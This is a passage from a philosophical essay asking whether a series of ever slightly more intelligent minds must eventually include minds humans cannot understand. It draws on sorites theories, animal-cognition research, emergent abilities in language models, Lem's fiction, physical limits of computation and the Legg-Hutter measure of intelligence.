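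Critics object that "some mind is the last one we can understand" would then be true even though no particular mind makes it true. Fine has since changed his view. In 2020 he argued that a case is borderline only relative to a range of cases, never in itself. Anyone who goes through the whole series must suspend judgement about some mind, but it need not be any particular one.

Supervaluation helps only once we have chosen a sense of "understand". Égré points out that the exact readings of a vague word like "tall" are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", while the meanings of an ambiguous word like "bat" are usually far apart. Two senses of "understand", predicting what a mind will do and grasping its concepts, are also far apart. Someone who switches from one to the other partway up the chain is no longer talking about the same kind of understanding.

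Derek Parfit reached a related view about personal identity. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) describes his imagined spectrum of cases, in which more and more of one person's memories are replaced by another's. Parfit asked whether identity changes sharply or smoothly along it, and concluded that in the middle cases the question is empty and need not have an answer. Whether we can understand mind 500 may also be an empty question, even if the answers for minds 1 and 1,000 are clear.

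Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose "we can understand mind 0" is true to degree 1, and the degree falls by 0.001 with each step, so that "we can understand mind 1,000" is true to degree 0. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, an "if–then" statement whose second part is less true than its first falls short of degree 1 by the difference. Every step of the upward argument is therefore true to degree 0.999, but the small losses add up, and after 1,000 steps the conclusion is completely false.

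*Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) presents Nicholas Smith's reason for preferring degrees of truth. If every statement must be either true or false, accepting tolerance leads to paradox, but rejecting it means a sudden jump from true to false between two almost identical cases. Smith replaces tolerance with closeness, the principle that a small change in the relevant features should make only a small change in how true the claim is.

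Égré illustrates a similar idea with probabilities. He treats the threshold for "tall" as variable, centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 170 cm has about a 2 per cent chance of counting as tall, and a man of 190 cm about a 98 per cent chance. But each extra millimetre between those heights raises the chance by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

Degrees seem natural for minds because understanding comes in degrees; we might follow most of one mind's reasoning and very little of another's. But critics of the theory observe that we sometimes cannot say which of two reddish patches is redder, because they differ in both hue and brightness. Similarly, we might follow one mind's mathematics but not its plans, and the reverse for another. There may be no answer to which mind we understand better, and if so, a single number between 0 and 1 is misleading.

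Contextualists think the standard for applying a word shifts as we go along the series. Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, considers 50 patches that run from red to orange. Two neighbouring patches both look red when we judge them as a pair, but we may see them as different when we judge each on its own. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, give an example with ages. People will classify an age of exactly 65 years as old when they compare it with 65 years and one day, but as middle-aged when they compare it with one day less than 65. The boundary moves between comparisons, so it never falls between the two cases we are comparing.

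If that is right, we should expect to class any mind with its slightly more intelligent neighbour whenever we picture the two side by side. This would reflect how we compare things, so it is no evidence that we could understand the thousandth mind. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness compares a vague boundary to the horizon, which you can walk towards without ever finding where it begins, because it moves as you do. What "we" refers to can shift in the same way if, like Moravec, we imagine ourselves changing as we move up the series of minds.

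One objection to contextualism is that an argument can exist even if nobody ever thinks it through. There could be sorites arguments about words that only creatures with a different type of mind can grasp, and no human speaker could shift the standard for such a word. The objection assumes that there could be concepts humans can't grasp, so it can't be used as evidence that there are any.

On all four theories, we could understand the minds at the bottom of the chain but not those at the top, without noticing the change at any step. So the lack of a visible break is no reason to think we could understand them all. But the theories also give no reason to believe the chain contains an incomprehensible mind, since the example assumed one.

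### Whether the small-step argument is a sorites

The small-step argument works even if a single step changes whether we can understand a mind, as the example of a sharp reach showed. A critic who accuses it of treating "comprehensible" as tolerant has therefore misread it.

There is, however, another tolerance premise in it. The claim that a slightly more intelligent mind is always possible has the same form as the claim about grains:

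1. Mind 0 is possible.
2. If mind *n* is possible, mind *n* + 1 is possible.

Therefore, every mind in the chain is possible, however long the chain.

We can make a similar argument about height. A man 1.8 metres tall is possible. If a man of a given height is possible, surely a man one millimetre taller is possible too. After 998,200 steps, we have to accept that a man could be a kilometre tall.

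Nobody believes this, because a man's weight grows faster than the strength of his legs, however small the steps in height. If you double his height and keep his proportions, he becomes eight times as heavy, but the cross-section of his leg bones is only four times as large, so each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load. At a kilometre tall, each square centimetre would carry more than 550 times the load, and his legs would have broken long before that. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 2.72 metres and needed leg braces to walk.

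The usual sorites about height differs from the argument about the kilometre-tall man. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (Dean and Sanders, 2025) adapts an example from the philosopher Rosanna Keefe, who imagines a line of men in which the first is 1.2 metres tall and each of the others is a millimetre taller than the man in front. If a millimetre never makes the difference between short and not short, then the man 1,000 places behind the first is short, even though he is 2.2 metres tall. Only the word "short" stops applying along Keefe's line, and every man in it could exist, whereas the argument about the kilometre-tall man reaches heights that no man could have.

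For this reason, the tolerance premise about possibility is easier to give up than the one about heaps. Anyone who has learned to use the word "heap" has learned to ignore a single grain, so a sharp boundary for heaps seems to conflict with the meaning of the word. The meaning of "possible" gives no such reason to think that small differences never matter. Physics has many sharp limits. For example, you can cool a warm object by a thousandth of a degree, and then by another, but nothing can be colder than absolute zero (−273.15 °C), and the small size of each step does not reveal that limit.

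The speed of light is an even closer parallel. An object with mass can travel at any speed below 299,792,458 metres per second but can never reach that speed. It can always go slightly faster, though near the limit the increase must be less than one metre per second. Every speed in the series therefore stays below the limit, as in the series of ever smaller gains in intelligence.

Dean and Sanders identify the assumption that rules out such cases. They call a scale Archimedean if enough copies of a small amount always add up to any larger amount, and they argue that even the familiar sorites about height assumes an Archimedean scale. It also relies on a way of adding lengths, such as laying two rods end to end, which gives "a millimetre more" the same meaning everywhere on the scale. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for intelligence. Adding the same amount of memory to two minds doesn't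 necessarily make both more intelligent by the same amount.

Dean and Sanders also discuss a version of the paradox for continuous change, which uses the principle that whatever is true up to a limit is true at the limit. Other philosophers trace the principle to Leibniz. The principle fails for possible speeds, since an object with mass can have any speed below that of light but cannot reach the speed of light. Replacing the separate steps in the chain of minds with continuous change would therefore not guarantee that the chain continues.

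### Why smaller steps do not help

A defender of the premise might want to make the steps smaller, though the argument would then need more of them. Dean and Sanders remark that we would presumably feel more confident about the tolerance premise for height if the unit were a micrometre or a nanometre.

Suppose the chain has 1,000 steps, and each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being possible if all the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole chain is possible is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If we divide each step into ten, each smaller step might have a 99.99 per cent chance, but there would be 10,000 of them, and the chance for the whole chain would still be about 37 per cent. That chance depends on how far the chain extends beyond the minds we know about, and using smaller steps doesn't change that distance.

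Philosophers who study possibility have a similar problem. It seems that a wooden table could have been made of slightly different wood, but not of completely different wood. Yet many slight differences add up to a complete one. *Modal perspectivalism* calls this kind of problem the tolerance puzzle and offers a new solution, on which what is possible depends on a perspective. It compares this solution with two existing ones, so the puzzle is evidently still open. The small-step argument avoids this problem because each mind in the chain can be a different one, rather than the same mind becoming more and more intelligent. But all the minds have to obey the same laws of nature, as the men and the moving objects do.

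A weaker and more plausible principle is that a small difference in degree *usually* makes no difference to what is possible. If a lake can be 40 metres deep, it would be surprising if one could not be 41 metres deep. So unless someone can name an obstacle, we should expect a mind slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human to be possible. But this reasoning becomes less and less reliable over thousands of steps, because a single exception along the way is enough to break the chain.

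The comparison with human height is unfair to the argument in one respect. The human body limits how tall a man can be, but structures with other materials and shapes can be much taller. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, for example, is 828 metres tall. The premise about minds doesn't require them to have human brains, so a limit on human brains would not refute it.

Even so, claiming that a tower could be a metre taller requires some knowledge of steel, wind and foundations. Claiming that a more intelligent mind is always possible requires similar knowledge about minds, such as what they gain from more memory or a better design and whether those gains continue. Human evolution provides some evidence for the steps that led to us. We need other evidence for the steps above us, and the small size of each step does not provide it.

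## Whether intelligence rises in small steps or in jumps

Describing intelligence as rising in steps assumes that every mind has a place on a scale, but there may be no such scale. Even if there is one, at some points on it the next possible mind may be much more intelligent than the last.

### One scale or many

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that there is a ladder of intelligence. If there were one, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, but no evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but much of the rest of its thinking is dim by our standards. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

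A total score doesn't solve this problem, as the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. To calculate one, we would have to list all the kinds of mental task, decide how much each one counts, and combine a mind's results. One set of weights might put the mind at level 3.56, and another set, just as reasonable, might put it at a very different level. For example, suppose mind A scores 9 for memory and 4 for reasoning, while mind B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, A averages 6.5 and B averages 6, so going from A to B is a step down. If reasoning counts double, A gets about 5.7 and B about 6.3, so the same move is a step up.

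Hanson objected more directly in his 1998 debate with Vinge. He doubted that comprehension follows a linear ranking in which no creature can understand one far above it. He thought it depends mainly on whether a mind can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. On this view, a goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it seems incapable of abstract thought, not because we are far above it.

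We can also fail to understand minds that nobody would place above us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that octopuses live so differently from us that we find them harder to understand than dogs and struggle even to make out their goals. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, are stranger still. They can mislabel a picture after a change too slight for any person to notice. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cites 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. So even if we could agree on a scale of intelligence, a mind's position on it would be a poor guide to whether we could understand that mind.

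### A path on which every ability rises

The small-step argument doesn't need a total score as long as every ability rises a little at each step. Any scoring that gives each ability positive weight will then rank the new mind above the old one. If mind A goes from 9 and 4 to 9.1 and 4.1, its total rises whether or not reasoning counts double. Many pairs of minds, such as A and B, will still have no definite order, but the argument only has to rank the minds along one path that starts with ours.

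Kelly doubts that such a path exists, because improving one thing usually makes something else worse. He compares a mind that does everything to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. He adds that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does physically. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages over AI systems as long as the two have different architectures.

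These are good reasons to think that no mind will beat every specialist at its own speciality, but the path requires each mind to beat only the one before it. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed. A squirrel has to fit all its abilities into a small skull, but a mind that gains memory and processing power can improve one ability without taking anything from another. The first minds on the path could be people with slightly better versions of the abilities they already have, so no difference in architecture would arise at the start.

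Losing some abilities along the way might not matter much. A mind with concepts that no human could learn would be beyond our understanding even if it spelled worse than we do. The requirement that no ability gets worse only gives "slightly more intelligent" a clear meaning.

We can learn less from the path about *new* abilities. Kelly himself expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that don't exist in nature, just as they built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings instead of copying the flapping of birds. A new ability might develop gradually or appear almost at once. Psychologists have long argued about whether something like this separates people from other animals.

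### Degree and kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between people and the higher animals, great as it is, is "one of degree and not of kind". He thought the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape was much wider than the gap between an ape and a person, and that "numberless gradations" filled the wider gap. According to Elmore, Darwin held that a break between the mental powers of animals and people would mean that the human mind was not a product of evolution by natural selection.

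Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that there is a break between animal and human minds. They accept that many animals can learn about relations they perceive, for example that two objects look alike, but they argue that only people reason about relations between relations. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike, because the child attends to the role each thing plays. Penn and colleagues think this ability helps explain human language, logic, causal reasoning and understanding of other minds.

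Their case rests largely on re-examining tests that animals had passed. In relational match-to-sample, an animal that sees the pair AA must choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of it. They seem to have grasped that two pairs can share the relation of sameness, but an animal could also pass by picking the display that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

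Edward Wasserman and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, which is 0 bits for any number of identical icons and log₂ *n* bits for *n* icons that are all different. Sixteen different icons therefore have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero. This fits the results of an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the matching task with displays of 16 icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons also did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

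In another study, baboons first learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or if neither was. They needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they got 80 per cent of new pairs right. They carried over very little of what they had learned about sameness in the first task to the last.

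The strongest evidence that an animal can reason by analogy comes from a chimpanzee named Sarah, who reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also did well with geometric shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, because each involves two features. Nobody has repeated her success with household objects, and Penn and colleagues consider that result weak evidence.

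Some hooded crows did better than simple association would predict. Eight crows learned to pick card A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. For some, the circles on the undersides of the cards shrank steadily from A to E, while for the others the circles were all the same size. The experimenters then rewarded D over E so many times that association alone should have made D a favourite. Only the crows that had seen the shrinking circles still chose B over D. Penn and colleagues accept that these crows may have formed a picture of the whole series. They deny that this amounts to understanding transitivity, because the experiment did not require the crows to tell a transitive relation from one that isn't.

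Animal species differ by degree on the matching test. Pigeons have passed it with 16 icons in each display, baboons with three or four, and chimpanzees with two. Penn and colleagues see a break between these animals and humans, who distinguish sharply between "no variety" and "any variety at all". But the gradual differences could also extend to humans, especially since the amount of variety in a display affects people's answers too.

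### What the critics accept

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed replies alongside the article. Bownds (2008) reports in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* that most commentators opposed the thesis, and several cited flexible relational abilities in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), whose own experiments supply part of the evidence, suggests that animals may lack the right upbringing. We do not yet know which early experiences prepare a child for relational thought, and an animal that had them might do better. He may be right, since an animal that fails a test without the best possible teaching could still be capable of passing it. However, baboons that need 14,576 extra trials seem to lack more than the right early experiences.

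Other commentators accepted the break but wanted it explained. The linguist Derek Bickerton complained that Penn and colleagues had only named it. He proposes that no species had the right kind of ideas for higher-order reasoning until words appeared. Without words, an animal may store what a leopard looks, sounds and smells like in separate parts of its brain, with no place where these combine into one idea of a leopard. It could react to a leopard but could not think about one in its absence.

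The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman thinks that Darwin and his critics are both right, because a small change in the brain can have enormous effects. Other primates can plan a series of actions, as when chimpanzees pile up boxes to reach a banana. Bridgeman suggests that our ancestors began to use the same machinery to put words in order. They could then take in their own statements as they took in other people's, so the conclusion of one thought could become the starting point of another. On this account, language could evolve quickly because it was "made mostly out of old parts".

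Penn and colleagues are closer to this position than their title suggests. *Darwin's mistake* grants that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and it describes the break as a difference in the *degree* to which brains approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules. In their response to the commentaries, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) conclude that their hypothesis is closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries. The gap they describe is between living species, and any intermediate creatures are extinct.

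A mind's abilities can therefore jump without a large change in how it is built. A defender of the small-step argument can use this to repair its second premise, by claiming that a slightly larger or better organised mind is always possible, rather than a slightly more intelligent one. Intelligence will rise as a result, the defender can add, perhaps very little at most steps and a great deal at a few.

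### Sudden abilities in language models

Language models allow a more direct test of this idea, because engineers can train similar systems at many sizes and compare them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, which included some kinds of arithmetic, models did little better than chance up to a certain size and then improved steeply.

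Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the steepness comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
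|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but anyone who looks only at the right-hand column will see almost no change and then a leap. When Schaeffer and his co-authors used measures that gave partial credit, many of the leaps became gradual slopes. The AI researcher Toby Walsh has a similar quibble about claims that intelligence will grow exponentially. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he points out that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

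The choice of measure may not explain every apparent jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models do no better than guessing on some tasks until their errors in predicting text fall below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks many times, from different random starting points. Some of the models learned the task well and others hardly at all. The share of successful runs changed smoothly as the models grew, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

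All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. Someone who follows nine of the ten steps in a proof still doesn't know why the theorem is true. If understanding another mind's reasoning is like this, a small drop in our ability to follow each step could quickly take us from following most of its arguments to following almost none.

The models improved by growing, whether or not the jumps in their abilities are real. If the jumps are real, they are examples of small-step growth producing new abilities, and if they are not, ability rises smoothly. However, most of these tests cover things that people can already do, so they provide little evidence about what growth would bring above the human level. A jump in arithmetic also need not be a jump in intelligence, since performance on one kind of task is weak evidence about performance on others.

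Further jumps in intelligence may also be possible but require far more computation each time. The Technium reports that Kelly once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that AI rises by levels, and that each additional level takes exponentially more computation.

### Lem's zones of silence

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined gaps between levels of intelligence that ordinary growth cannot cross. His book *Imaginary Magnitude* presents the lectures of Golem XIV, a fictional military computer that has outgrown its builders and tells them about minds greater than its own. Golem asks its audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon. The brain's IQ rises to 200, 300 and 400, until it enters a "zone of silence", where further growth paralyses it because it can no longer work as it did before and can't yet work as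 the stronger mind it might become. If it gets through, it emerges far more powerful, with another zone somewhere above it.

Evolution cannot take a species through such a zone, because animals with paralysed brains do not survive. Golem compares the minds on the far side to islands of mathematical truth that no step-by-step progress can reach, and credits Kurt Gödel with proving that such islands exist. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. But mathematicians can prove some of these truths by adopting further axioms, so the comparison is less discouraging than Golem makes it sound.

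Golem crossed the first zone by dividing itself into a part that would change and a part that would carry out the change. It also prepared a rescue program in case the attempt failed, but later realised that the rescue could not have worked and that it had been lucky. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, got stuck and disintegrated. In Lem's story, no mind can be sure beforehand whether it will get through a zone or be trapped there, because planning a safe crossing takes abilities that it would gain only on the other side.

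Golem is one zone above human beings and can still lecture to them, though they don't understand much of what it says. Another computer, Honest Annie, is one zone above Golem, and people hear nothing from her. Golem finds her about as hard to communicate with as people find Golem. In this story, then, a mind can communicate with minds up to about one zone above its own, but only poorly.

This is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such zones exist, and Golem admits that it doesn't know why intelligence should come in layers. But Lem describes a believable way for small steps to fail. Evolution can only follow a route if every intermediate form survives and reproduces. An engineer can keep a half-built machine in the workshop for years, and so may be able to follow routes that evolution can't.

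### Three kinds of jump

A person who claims that intelligence comes in jumps could mean that there was a jump *below* us, between other animals and human beings. Even if Penn and colleagues are right about this, it does no harm to the small-step argument, which starts with human minds. It may even help, because our ancestors did get across. (Some people believe that this was also the last jump, after which a mind can understand anything, but that is a separate claim.)

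Alternatively, there could be a jump above us that growth can cross. This would make the second premise false as it stands, but the repaired version about size and organisation would still hold. The jump could also bring incomprehensible minds closer. Suppose again that each mind is 1 per cent more intelligent than the one before and can understand minds up to 1.5 times its own level. Without a jump, the first mind we cannot understand is the 41st. If the tenth step adds 60 per cent instead of 1, the ninth mind is at about 1.09 times our level and the tenth at about 1.75, so we cannot understand the tenth. The ninth mind cannot understand it either, because its limit is about 1.64, so neighbours in the chain would no longer always understand each other.

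A gap above us would stop the climb only if growth could not cross it, and, like a ceiling, it would block the conclusion only if it were low. If the gap began at twice our level, the chain would still contain 69 minds above ours, and the last 29 would be beyond our understanding, so the gap would not block the conclusion.

Even a low gap would not show that minds beyond it are impossible. Two computer programs can both work even if nobody could turn one into the other a character at a time, because most of the versions in between would crash. Programmers can write the second program separately. Similarly, engineers achieved propeller flight without gradually breeding propellers into birds. A mind beyond the gap might also come from a complete redesign, as Golem's did, or from a starting point quite unlike a human brain.

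But the argument from small steps gives a reason to believe only in minds that a series of gains could reach, so anyone who appeals to another route can't rely on it. They would need an independent reason to think that a mind on the far side of a gap is possible. The gap alone doesn't show that such a mind is impossible, and anyone who wants to show that would have to argue that intelligence has a ceiling.

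## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Intelligence can keep increasing along an endless series of minds without ever passing a fixed level. Suppose again that our own level is 1 and that we can understand minds up to 1.5. The first mind above us gains 0.2, the next gains 0.1, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains add up to 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the series approaches 1.4 but never reaches it. Every mind in the series is below 1.5, so we could understand all of them, even though there is always a more intelligent one.

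If the first gain is only 0.02 but each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the last, the gains add up to 0.02/0.01 = 2. The series so approaches 3, and the 29th mind is the first that we cannot understand.

| Steps above us | Gains that halve | Gains that shrink by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 10 | just under 1.40 | 1.19 |
| 28 | just under 1.40 | 1.49 |
| 29 | just under 1.40 | 1.51 |
| 100 | just under 1.40 | 2.27 |
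| Limit | 1.40 | 3.00 |

The series with the lower limit is well ahead after ten steps, so fast early growth doesn't show that the limit is high. A limit answers the small-step argument only if we can understand minds up to that limit, which is true here of 1.4 but not of 3. But if we could understand minds only up to 1.2, even the second mind in the halving series, at 1.3, would be beyond us.

Walsh uses a series of gains, each half the last, to show that a system could improve itself infinitely often and never more than double its intelligence, as long as the first gain is no more than half the starting level. He also suggests that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its own complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate from primate brain sizes that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. But if that limit depends on brain size, a larger brain could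 presumably manage more. Walsh sees no reason to think that a ceiling on intelligence is close to our level, and little reason to think that it must be far above us. To get further, we have to look at particular ceilings.

### What physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information always takes energy. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* applies this principle to the brain. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

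The brain probably needs far less than that. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second is enough to do what the brain does. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, he also gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, based on the brain's known mechanisms, and considers it unlikely that the true figure exceeds the limit set by energy.

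Landauer's principle does not set an upper limit for all minds, because a mind could use more than 20 watts. Even at 20 watts the limit may not be firm, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

There is also a limit on speed. Hans Bremermann conjectured in 1962 that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram of its mass. He got this figure by dividing the energy in a gram of matter, *mc*², by Planck's constant and rounding up. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, and relies instead on Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state.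 Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The system can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second.

Lloyd applies the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among more components doesn't raise the total rate, because each component then has less energy and runs more slowly.

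No one knows how to build such a machine, which would have to use all the energy in its own matter for calculation. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. For a more realistic computer that stores its information in atomic nuclei, it gives a maximum of 10³⁹ serial operations a second.

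These operations are much simpler than the arithmetic ones in Carlsmith's estimate. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, allows 100,000 of them for each clock cycle of an ordinary computer. If we allow the same number for each arithmetic operation, the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ simple operations a second, and the computer made of nuclei could still do 10¹⁹ times as many.

### From computation to intelligence

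The height of this ceiling for minds depends on how much intelligence extra computation would add. Thorstad argues that it would add little. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

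Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount to a mind's level. A factor of 10¹⁹ is about 63 doublings. If each adds 0.01, the computer made of nuclei reaches about 1.63, which is too high for us to understand. If each adds 0.005, it reaches only about 1.32, and we could understand it. A computer with the mass of the Earth instead of a kilogram would have another 82 doublings and could reach about 1.73 even at the lower rate, although signals would take longer to cross it. Physics therefore sets a low limit on intelligence only if more computing power adds extremely little intelligence.

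Whether a chess or Go program has improved linearly or exponentially depends on how its ability is measured. Playing strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. When a program's rating rises steadily, those odds therefore rise exponentially.

More computation might also produce only faster thoughts of the kind we already have, as with Vinge's prisoner. The physical figures therefore leave a lot of room for minds more powerful than ours, but they don't show that any of those minds would be incomprehensible to us.

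### A measure with a highest score

Some researchers define intelligence in a way that gives it a maximum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. *V* is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count more than complicated ones. The total always lies between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score.

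Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses games to explain how intelligence could have a maximum. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a player who never makes a mistake, and many people already play that well. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but this takes so much computation that players can only approach it in practice. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, is out of reach in a stronger sense, because no computer can calculate its choices exactly.

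We can't conclude much from a maximum of 1 until we know where humans are on the scale. If our score were 0.7, AIXI's would be only 1.43 times as high, and a reach of 1.5 would cover every possible mind. If our score were 0.5, minds scoring above 0.75 would be beyond us with the same reach. But we could replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), which keeps the minds in the same order. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and there is no longer a highest finite score.

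Hutter discusses this rescaling and prefers the original scale for chess, on which an extra 0.001 always means a slightly better player. Yet he suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which survives or holds power, as a split second can decide a race. If so, differences in score are a poor guide to how much one mind differs from another, and we cannot infer from the ratio of two scores whether one mind could understand the other.

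Hutter asks whether humans might already be so near the upper limit of intelligence that machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us "but not incomprehensibly so". He doubts it but cannot rule it out. In favour of the idea, he observes that behaviour people once called irrational often turns out to be sensible once we identify the right goal. Against it, he points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and that he knows of no good argument for placing humans near the end of that series.

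If human intelligence were near the upper limit, minds at that limit could differ only in their speed and the information they had. Hutter says we could then record such minds and follow them in slow motion, for as long as our recording equipment could keep up.

Mathematicians understand AIXI's decision rule well enough to prove theorems about it. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. But some of those programs might describe the world in concepts that no human has, so people who understand the rule might still be unable to follow AIXI's reasoning in a particular case.

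### Problems that defeat every mind

A superior mind could not play tic-tac-toe better than we can, because we can play it perfectly. It may also do little better than us at tasks so hard that no mind can do them well.

If a lock has *n* switches, each either up or down, and opens for only one combination, finding it by trial and error may take 2ⁿ attempts. Each extra switch doubles that number, so a mind a thousand times faster than ours could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Even if each operation had tested one combination, that would have been enough to try every combination on a lock with at most 398 switches.

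Some problems cannot be solved by any computer, however fast. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Walsh expects that even superhuman minds will face classes of problems they cannot solve well, or even approximately.

But a problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy. There are about 10⁶¹⁴ ways to arrange 300 different numbers in a row, yet any computer can sort them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try every arrangement. Bremermann concluded from his own limit that progress on such problems would have to come from better methods rather than speed. Walsh also grants that many results about computational difficulty concern the worst case, while much AI research looks for shortcuts that work in ordinary cases. A superior mind might know shortcuts that we have never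 thought of, and those could be the thoughts we fail to understand.

Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, halving the initial measurement error extends a forecast by only two days, and making the measurement a thousand times more precise extends it by about 20 days. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from removing the error completely. No real mind could match the intellect Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them.

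A superior mind could often work around the problem. It could predict averages where it couldn't predict details, or keep a system in a controllable state, as a good pinball player does with the ball. Hutter raises the related possibility that any mind can do only so much with a limited amount of information, however long it thinks.

Such limits reduce the advantage a superior mind would have over us at particular tasks. They do much less to weaken the claim that it could have thoughts we cannot follow. Neither physicists nor goldfish can forecast next year's weather, but physicists understand why they can't. Similarly, a mind far above ours might fail to open the lock with 400 switches and still have a theory of locks that no human could learn.

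### Why slower growth is not a ceiling

Many objections to an intelligence explosion concern how fast intelligence will grow. In the 1998 debate with Vinge, Hanson considered an engineer who repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 per cent more intelligent. If the task stayed equally hard, each round would take less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. Hanson expected the task to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. For example, schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience.

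Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. He argues that the fish become harder to catch no matter who is fishing, so artificial researchers would face the same difficulty. They would also face bottlenecks. For example, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time shrinks to almost nothing and the rest stays the same, the whole algorithm becomes only about ten times faster.

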